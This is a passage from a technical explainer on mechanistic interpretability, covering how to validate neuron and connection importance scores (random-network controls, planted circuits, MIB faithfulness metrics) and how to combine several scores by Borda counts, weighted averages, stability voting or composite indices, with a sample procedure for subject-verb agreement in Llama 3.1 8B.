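The score's top 40 neurons for addition include 17 of the 28 that the earlier method found, while a random list of 40 would include about 0.08 of them on average. This is more convincing than agreement between two gradient scores because the methods have little in common. But it is still only agreement with another method, and the original 28 may not be a complete list. The other 23 neurons in the top 40 could be mistakes or neurons that the earlier method missed. Removing those 23 and testing the model on new addition problems would help to show which they are. The study reports this comparison only for activation times gradient, so it doesn't show whether a simpler score would have found the same neurons.

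### Random networks

Another control is to change the network so that the correct scores must change. Suppose we keep the first ten layers of a model and replace all later weights with random numbers. The activations of neurons in layer 10 stay the same because they don't depend on later layers, so activation size ranks these neurons as before, with or without output length. But the neurons' effects on the output have changed completely, so neither score can be measuring those effects.

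A gradient score passes this check automatically because the gradient depends on the later layers, so passing is weak evidence that the score is accurate. The ranking also has to change in the right way, and checking that requires exact ablation on a sample of neurons.

Researchers can check the conclusions they draw from a score by also applying it to a fully random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Neurons in an untrained network affect its output, so a good score shouldn't give them all zeros. But if the highest-scoring neurons in an untrained network seem to form a grammar circuit, the same evidence can't establish that a trained network has one.

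### Networks with known mechanisms

A score is easier to judge when we know how the network works, as we do for the tiny four-neuron network. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) extends this idea to transformers trained to follow a circuit chosen in advance, so the correct components are known without relying on another importance score.

Part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach. It measures how well different methods rank a model's connections, using a model trained to perform indirect object identification with a known circuit. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

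A score can have a high AUROC and still produce a poor short list. If 20 of 10,000 connections belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.99 means that the average circuit connection ranks below about 100 connections from outside the circuit. The top 20 might contain no circuit connections at all. The problem would be worse for neurons, since a language model has hundreds of thousands of them and only a few hundred may matter for a task.

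A method that works on a planted circuit may not work on one that developed during ordinary training, because the trained circuit may have more redundancy. Which components count as part of a planted circuit can also depend on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues found with their character-counting transformer.

For ordinary models, where the circuit is unknown, Mueller and colleagues keep a circuit of a given size and replace all other activations with those from a matched prompt. They fix the matched prompt for each example so that they test competing methods on the same task. A private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

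If $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(N)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

For example, if the three values are 1, 4 and −2, the circuit recovers 3 of the 6 points lost by replacing everything, so $f$ is 0.5. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarise the curve in two ways:

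$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, and higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits differ from the model, and 0 is best.

CPR and CMD can rank methods in opposite orders. If one method's circuits have an $f$ of 1.5 at every size and another's have 0.9, the first method has the better CPR (1.5 against 0.9), but the second has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.5, where lower is better). The first method would suit someone looking for components that help with the task, while the second would be better for explaining everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

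Both measures give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with more than 20% of the connections account for 80% of the range of $k$, and those with less than 1% account for only 1% of it. The 200 or so neurons that were enough for subject-verb agreement are 0.04% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so that result would barely affect either measure if it were applied to neurons unchanged. Spacing the sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale would solve this.

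Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did best at locating circuits. As with the other deletion tests, this is partly because the evaluation measures the effects of patching, which attribution patching estimates. The circuits in their benchmark consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, so the result doesn't show which score is best for individual neurons.

### Checking the test itself

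Tests of validity can disagree as much as the scores they evaluate. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) introduced a benchmarking platform called Meta-Rank and found that the ranking of attribution methods for image classifiers depended on the evaluation setting. The results for weight rows show the same kind of disagreement.

Eswar and colleagues summarise each score with a validity gap, the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked ones. The table shows which score did best by this measure and which did the least damage when its lowest-ranked rows were removed. Each removal took out 30% of rows, and the table excludes their combined ranking.

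| Model | Least damage from the lowest-ranked rows | Largest validity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | LRP | LRP |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Integrated gradients | LRP |
| Qwen3 8B | Integrated gradients | Weight size |
| Gemma 3 12B | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |

The same score is best on both measures in only two of the five models. In Qwen, removing the rows ranked lowest by weight size raised perplexity to 7.4 million from 18.6, so the score failed badly. Removing the highest-ranked rows raised it to 1.66 billion, which gave weight size the largest gap even though both removals ruined the model. Mean activation also had a larger gap than LRP in three of the five models.

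Most of this problem disappears if one subtracts losses instead of perplexities. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the gap becomes

$$\log \text{PPL}_{\text{high}} - \log \text{PPL}_{\text{low}}$$

For Qwen, this gives 11.7 for integrated gradients, 10.9 for LRP, 8.5 for mean activation and 5.4 for weight size. With the same change, LRP and integrated gradients score higher than weight size, Wanda and mean activation in all five models. The study's main conclusion therefore holds, but its headline measure is a poor way to show it.

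Eswar and colleagues also argue that the subtraction cancels the general disruption from removing rows, because both sides remove the same number. This is true only if the disruption adds the same amount to both sides, which is doubtful. Rows ranked high by mean activation have large outputs by definition, so setting them to zero changes the model's internal state more than zeroing the same number of low-ranked rows.

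A more general way to check a test is to make a good answer worse on purpose and see whether its score drops. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this for metrics used to grade descriptions of what a neuron responds to. They removed correct concept labels or added incorrect ones, and the scores from many common metrics barely changed.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are in French, and a neuron is active on exactly those 100. The table shows how four possible grades for the description "French text" change when half the correct labels are missing, or when 100 other texts are wrongly labelled as French.

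| Grade | Correct labels | Half missing | 100 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled texts that activate the neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of activating texts that have the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of all texts where label and activity match | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard index of labelled and activating texts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the Jaccard index clearly detects both errors. The third grade barely changes, despite looking strict, because most texts neither have the label nor activate the neuron.

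The same check would work for importance scores. One could take a top-k set that does well in a deletion test, replace half of its neurons with random ones from the same layers, and repeat the test. If the damage stays about the same, the test can't distinguish a good set from one that is half random.

The high end of the test on weight rows would probably fail this check. Removing the highest-ranked 5% of rows in Llama 3.1 8B gave perplexities of 611,000 for LRP, 653,000 for integrated gradients and 715,000 for mean activation. The model was already useless in all three cases, so these numbers don't show which score ranked the rows best. That 5% is almost 69,000 rows, while a researcher looking for a circuit may want a few hundred. The test would need to start with much smaller sets.

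## How can several scores be combined into a more robust one?

In Eswar and colleagues' tests, deleting neurons based on even the best single score badly damaged the model. Combining scores can help if their errors fall on different neurons. But a combination can also be worse than every score in it, and someone has to choose how to combine them.

### Five methods

Suppose $m$ scores rate the same $n$ neurons. Let $s_{ij}$ be the value that score $j$ gives neuron $i$, and let $r_{ij}$ be the neuron's rank under that score, with 1 for the most important. Subtracting score $j$'s mean from $s_{ij}$ and dividing by the score's standard deviation gives the standardised value $z_{ij}$.

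| Method | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised values | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j z_{ij}$ | one extreme value can decide the result |
| Borda count | $\sum_j (n - r_{ij})$ | ignores the size of the gaps between neurons |
| Intersection of top-k sets | keep $i$ if $r_{ij} \le k$ for every $j$ | drops a neuron that any one score misses |
| Weighting by reliability | $\sum_j w_j z_{ij}$, with $w_j \propto \sqrt{\text{rel}_j}\,/\,(1-\text{rel}_j)$ | favours scores that are stable but wrong |
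| Composite of different qualities | $\sum_j w_j q_{ij}$ | no experiment can show which weights are right |

In the last row, $q_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s value for quality $j$, such as its effect on the output or how selectively it responds.

The Borda count comes from voting. Each score gives a neuron one point for every neuron it ranks below it, so sorting by total points is the same as sorting by average rank. Here is an example with five neurons and three scores:

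| Neuron | Score A | Score B | Score C | Ranks | Borda points | Average standardised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2, 1, 2 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 3, 3, 1 | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4, 5, 3 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | −0.66 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | −0.94 |

Neuron 2 ranks first in the Borda count, but neuron 1 has the highest average because its score from A is five times as high as any other neuron's. The intersection of the top-3 sets contains only neurons 2 and 3, since score C ranks neuron 1 fourth. The Borda count and the intersection limit the harm if the 10 is an estimation error, but they discard the most useful information in the table if it reflects a large real effect. Removing neuron 1 and measuring the change would show which is the case.

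Borda averaging also has a problem in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, most of which have almost no effect. A neuron that ranks 1st on one score and 200,000th on another has an average rank of about 100,000. It therefore ranks below a neuron that is 10,000th on both, even though no researcher would put the second neuron on a short list. Giving points only for the top few hundred places, as Fan and colleagues did in NeuronVote, reduces this problem.

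### When averaging reduces error

Suppose every score equals the true effect plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average of $m$ scores then has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With four scores and independent errors, the variance of their average falls to a quarter of $\sigma^2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it falls only to $0.775\sigma^2$, and adding more scores of the same kind cannot bring it below $0.7\sigma^2$. If ten gradient scores all miss a saturated neuron, their average will miss it too.

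Averaging two scores can also be less accurate than using the better one alone if the other is much worse. If their errors are independent and have variances of 1 and 4, the error of the plain average has a variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for the better score. Weighting the better score by 0.8 and the other by 0.2 lowers the variance to 0.8.

Weighting scores by their reliability can favor a poor score, because reliability measures only how well a score repeats. If we treat the stability figures that Eswar and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B as reliabilities, the formula in the table gives Wanda about 96% of the total weight among Wanda, mean activation, LRP and integrated gradients. Yet Wanda did the worst of the four in that model's deletion test. It is safer to measure the exact effects of a random sample of neurons, choose the weights whose combined score best predicts those effects,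 and then check the weights on other neurons.

Averaging scores works only if they estimate the same target effect. In the four-neuron network, neuron 1 scores 0 by single removal and 0.5 by the Shapley value. The average, 0.25, is neither the loss from deleting the neuron nor its share of the credit, and more data wouldn't change that.

### Combining relevance propagation and integrated gradients

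Eswar and colleagues combined LRP and integrated gradients by averaging each row's rank under the two methods. They expected the methods to fail in different places.

They also tested several controls. In one, they shuffled the integrated gradients ranking before averaging it with LRP's. In others, they removed only the rows in both methods' lowest 30%, or only those in one method's lowest 30%. The table gives perplexity after each removal. The shares for the last three selections are estimated from the published overlap between the two methods.

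| Rows removed | Share of all rows | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Lowest by LRP | 30% | 830 | 724 |
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 30% | 97.8 | 229 |
| Lowest by Borda average | 30% | 66.1 | 187 |
| Lowest by LRP averaged with a shuffled ranking | 30% | 119 | 276 |
| Low on both methods | about 20% | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Low on LRP only | about 10% | 28.0 | 63.1 |
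| Low on integrated gradients only | about 10% | 28.3 | 41.7 |

At 30%, the Borda average did less damage than either method in four of the five models. In Gemma 3 12B, it was slightly worse than integrated gradients (141 against 135).

The advantage of the Borda average depended on how many rows were removed and how the damage was measured. With 20% of Llama 3.1 8B's rows removed, it had lower perplexity than integrated gradients (30 against 39), but also lower accuracy on question-answering and language tasks (43% against 48%). In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the lowest 10% of rows by Borda average raised perplexity to 257, compared with 34 for LRP and 26 for integrated gradients. A combination can therefore be much worse than both of its parts. This may be because averaging can select rows that neither method would have removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, such rows made up 9.6% of those selected at a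 removal rate of 10%, but only 1.3% at 30%.

Surprisingly, averaging LRP's ranking with a shuffled control ranking, which contains no information about individual rows, lowered perplexity from 830 to 119. Measured in loss, that is about three quarters of the improvement from LRP to the real Borda average. Eswar and colleagues point out that the real average still did better, so integrated gradients contributed something. But much of LRP's failure seems to come from removing certain rows together, and random changes to the selection were enough to break up some of those combinations.

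### Rows that only one method selects

The rows that both methods rank low gave a perplexity of 10.7, almost the same as the intact model's. This selection is smaller than the others, so the Borda average at 20% is a fairer comparison. The intersection still looks far better, since the Borda average gave a perplexity of 30.0.

However, the perplexity of 10.7 after removing the intersection is hard to reconcile with another published result, in which removing the lowest 5% of rows by Borda average raised perplexity to 12.6. The published overlaps imply that all those rows are in the lowest 20% on both methods, so the intersection should include them. If it does, removing about four times as many rows, including the same 5%, did less damage. This is possible because removing one component can offset the loss of another, but the intersection may also have contained fewer or different rows than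 its description implies. The experiment needs repeating with the number of rows stated.

When about 10% of all rows were removed, the Borda average was better at finding rows that are safe to remove, with a perplexity of 16.2, compared with 28.0 for removing the rows that only LRP ranked low. Eswar and colleagues also conclude that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than rows on which they agree, but they base this on comparing the 28.0 with the Borda average's perplexity of 66.1 when 30% of rows were removed.

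The disagreements are still informative. LRP's lowest 30% consists of rows that both methods rank low and rows that only LRP ranks low. Removing these two sets separately gave perplexities of 10.7 and 28.0, but removing them together gave 830. If the sets were as described, most of the damage came from losing both at once, as happens with redundant neurons. In that case, the higher ranking from integrated gradients was a good reason to be cautious about removing some of the rows that LRP ranked low.

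Requiring agreement worked less well at the top of the ranking. In Qwen3 8B, removing the rows that both methods ranked in their highest 30% gave a perplexity of about 159,000, against 28.3 million for the Borda average and 58.9 million for rows that only LRP ranked that high. The average with a shuffled ranking gave 41.2 million, which is also higher than the real Borda average. These results suggest that the intersection leaves out important rows that only one method finds. The evidence is weak, because a perplexity of 159,000 is already slightly worse than guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens, and the intersection again removes fewer rows.

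An important neuron may appear on only one list because the other method misses it due to saturation or cancellation, or because several neurons do the same job and the two methods pick different ones. Eswar and colleagues saw something like the second case when they removed rows to make models refuse harmful requests. The top 1% of rows by LRP and by integrated gradients had a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06, yet removing either set increased refusals.

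They also tried the Borda average on this task, in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. It produced the most refusals for three of five kinds of harmful request, though some of the differences were within sampling error. It did worst on legal topics, with 38% of requests refused, compared with 48% for LRP and 54% for integrated gradients.

The best combination therefore depends on which mistake is worse. When choosing neurons to delete, it is cautious to require several scores to agree, although the selected neurons still need to be tested as a group. When looking for important neurons, it makes more sense to run an exact test on every neuron that any good score ranks highly, because these tests can remove false candidates but can't recover neurons that were left out.

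### Keeping what recurs

Another approach is to run one method under many settings and keep the components that keep appearing. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this for connections between model components. Its stability score for a connection $e$ is the share of $B$ configurations whose circuit $C_b$ contains it:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}[e \in C_b]$$

*The Parliament in the Model*, the author's summary of the work, reports that the main experiments kept connections that appeared in more than half of the configurations. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the resulting circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits and explained the model's behaviour about as well. The union is a weak baseline, because one very loose setting can make it huge. A single circuit of the same size as the combined one would be a stronger baseline.

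The stability score is informative only if the settings that vary between configurations can change the order of the neurons. The paper describes varying the pruning thresholds, while the summary also mentions varying the attribution method and the examples. Suppose only one cut-off varies, and the five configurations keep the top 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 neurons of the same ranking. A neuron ranked 250th appears in three of the five. Keeping the neurons that appear in more than half of the configurations gives exactly the top 300, which a single run with a cut-off of 300 would also give.

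*CIRCUS* adapts a statistical method called stability selection, which refits a model on random subsets of the data and can limit the expected rate of false discoveries. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee doesn't apply to configurations chosen by the researcher. If eight of ten configurations use gradient scores, a neuron that ranks highly only on gradient scores gets a score of 0.8, but this doesn't mean it has an 80% chance of being important.

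Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, stay closer to the original method. They ran a circuit-finding algorithm on 1,000 random subsamples of the data and kept the neurons that appeared in more than half of the resulting circuits. On five benchmarks, this gave more accurate circuits than a single run. Leaving out neurons with nearly even votes improved accuracy further and made the circuits smaller. This is good evidence that voting removes sampling noise, but it would not remove a bias in the algorithm, which would affect all 1,000 runs.

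Combining different kinds of methods can help with such biases. Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged three variants of attribution patching for connections, then added a fourth method that learns a mask. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the error of both combinations in three settings, using the CMD measure, on which 0 is perfect. Adding the learned mask lowered the error from 0.07 to 0.04 in the setting where the three variants had done worst. It made no difference in another setting and raised the error from 0.02 to 0.03 in the third. Mondorf and colleagues weighted the four methods equally, which they list as a limitation.

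### One number for several qualities

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, combines qualities that were never meant to be the same. His InterpScore rates how interpretable a neuron is, using ten units from an image layer of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images and text:

$$\text{InterpScore} = \tfrac{1}{4}(S + C + R + H)$$

- $S$, selectivity, is how well the neuron's activation separates images of a concept from other images.
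- $C$, causality, is how far the model's final image representation moves when the neuron's activation is zero or doubled.
- $R$, robustness, is how little the activation changes when noise or other disturbances leave the image recognisable.
- $H$, human consistency, is how often people recognise the concept in images that strongly activate the neuron.

Equal weights don't give the four qualities equal influence, because a quality affects the ranking only if it differs between neurons. All ten neurons had a selectivity of about 1.00, so that quarter of the score is nearly constant. Human consistency varies most, and in Bocini's published results it has a correlation of 0.86 with InterpScore. Causality, the only quality that measures an effect on the model, has a correlation of about 0.01.

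Standardising causality, robustness and human consistency before averaging them seems just as reasonable, and changes the order:

| Neuron's concept | $C$ | $R$ | $H$ | InterpScore | Rank | Rank after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 | 1 | 1 |
| Sailboat | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 | joint 3 | 7 |
| Arabic alphabet | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 | 7 | 4 |
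| Fashion model | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 | 8 | 6 |

Bocini calls equal weights a pragmatic default and suggests that researchers with a particular use in mind should choose their weights in advance. This prevents them from picking weights to suit the result, but the weights may still be wrong. When several scores estimate one target effect, researchers can use exact ablation to find which weights work best, but there is no such measurement for interpretability in this sense.

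Human recognition is part of the score, so it can only serve as an outside check if it is left out. Bocini left it out and compared it with the average of the other three qualities. The rank correlation was 0.33, which isn't statistically significant with ten neurons. He also recommends publishing the four values alongside the composite. The four values are more useful for most purposes. For example, someone who wants to change what a model does can look at causality and ignore the rest.

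### A procedure for one behaviour

The following procedure uses fast scores to choose candidate neurons, measures their effects with exact interventions, and separately checks for redundancy and for whether the results depend on the researcher's choices. The example is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and the sample sizes are only suggestions.

1. **Fix the target effect.** Before computing any scores, write down the inputs, output measure, reference value and unit. Here the target is the average fall in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb when one neuron takes its activation from a matched sentence at every token position. Set aside some whole sentence templates for the final test.

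2. **Screen every neuron with a gradient score.** Run attribution patching on 200 prompts, taking the gradient after the activation function, and store the score for each prompt. Rank the neurons by both their signed average and their average absolute score. If a second score such as RelP is available, add its top neurons to the candidates.

3. **Flag unreliable estimates.** The reliability score compares the expected error of an estimate with its size. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang got 97% of the benefit of second-order correction at 28% of the cost by correcting only flagged heads. Since that correction does little for neurons measured after the activation function, it is better to use their flags to choose additional candidates for exact testing.

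4. **Intervene exactly on a shortlist and a random sample of the rest.** Patching 500 candidates and 500 other neurons on 200 prompts takes 200,000 forward passes, compared with about 92 million for every neuron. The random sample shows how large the gradient errors are outside the shortlist, but it can't rule out rare misses. If none of the 500 has a large effect, up to 0.6% of the remaining neurons still could, at 95% confidence, and that is about 2,700 neurons. Patching random groups of low-scoring neurons, as Kramár and colleagues did, can find such neurons with less computation.

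5. **Test groups.** Remove sets of candidates that score highly on the same prompts or write in similar directions. For each member, measure the effect of removing it alone and the further effect of removing it once the rest of its group is gone. With six or fewer candidates, test all the subsets.

6. **Bootstrap over prompts.** Resample whole templates where possible. Give each exact effect a 95% interval and report how often each candidate enters the top-k set.

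7. **Vary one choice at a time.** Repeat the exact measurements on the shortlist with zero ablation, then with mean ablation, then with log probability as the output measure, and so on. Keep the results separate, since each has its own target effect.

8. **Run a deletion test on the held-out templates.** Remove the top 10, 30 and 100 neurons and compare the damage with that from random neurons in the same layers and from neurons that matter for another task. Include the best single score in the comparison. If the combined ranking doesn't beat it, use the single score.

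Measuring a neuron's effect exactly, by patching it on a few prompts, can also improve its gradient estimates on the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's gradient error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. For example, if the gradient overstates a neuron's effect by 0.1 on the first 20 prompts, subtracting 0.1 from its estimates on the next 180 should bring them closer to its true effect.

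The table shows what the results might look like for five neurons. **All the numbers are invented.** Each effect is a drop in the logit difference, and the fifth column gives the effect of removing a neuron after the rest of its group has already been removed.

| Neuron | Gradient estimate | Exact patching (95% interval) | Share of resamples in top 100 | Effect with group removed | Zero ablation |
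|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.40 (0.36 to 0.44) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.30) | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Neuron A is important by every measure. The others need different descriptions, and an average of the columns would hide the reasons:

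- **Neuron B has a backup.** Its report should give both effects, 0.03 alone and 0.61 without the rest of its group, and name the other members. Calling it unimportant would be misleading, but so would listing it as necessary on its own.
- **Neuron C has a poor gradient estimate.** The exact value of 0.05 replaces the estimate of 0.31, since both measure the same target effect.
- **Neuron D has the same activation on both sentences.** It doesn't help the model tell singular from plural, but deleting it would do serious damage. Both results are correct, so the report should state the reference value next to each.
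- **Neuron E is uncertain.** The scores agree on its average effect, but the interval includes zero. More templates might settle this, and until then its place in the top 100 is undecided.
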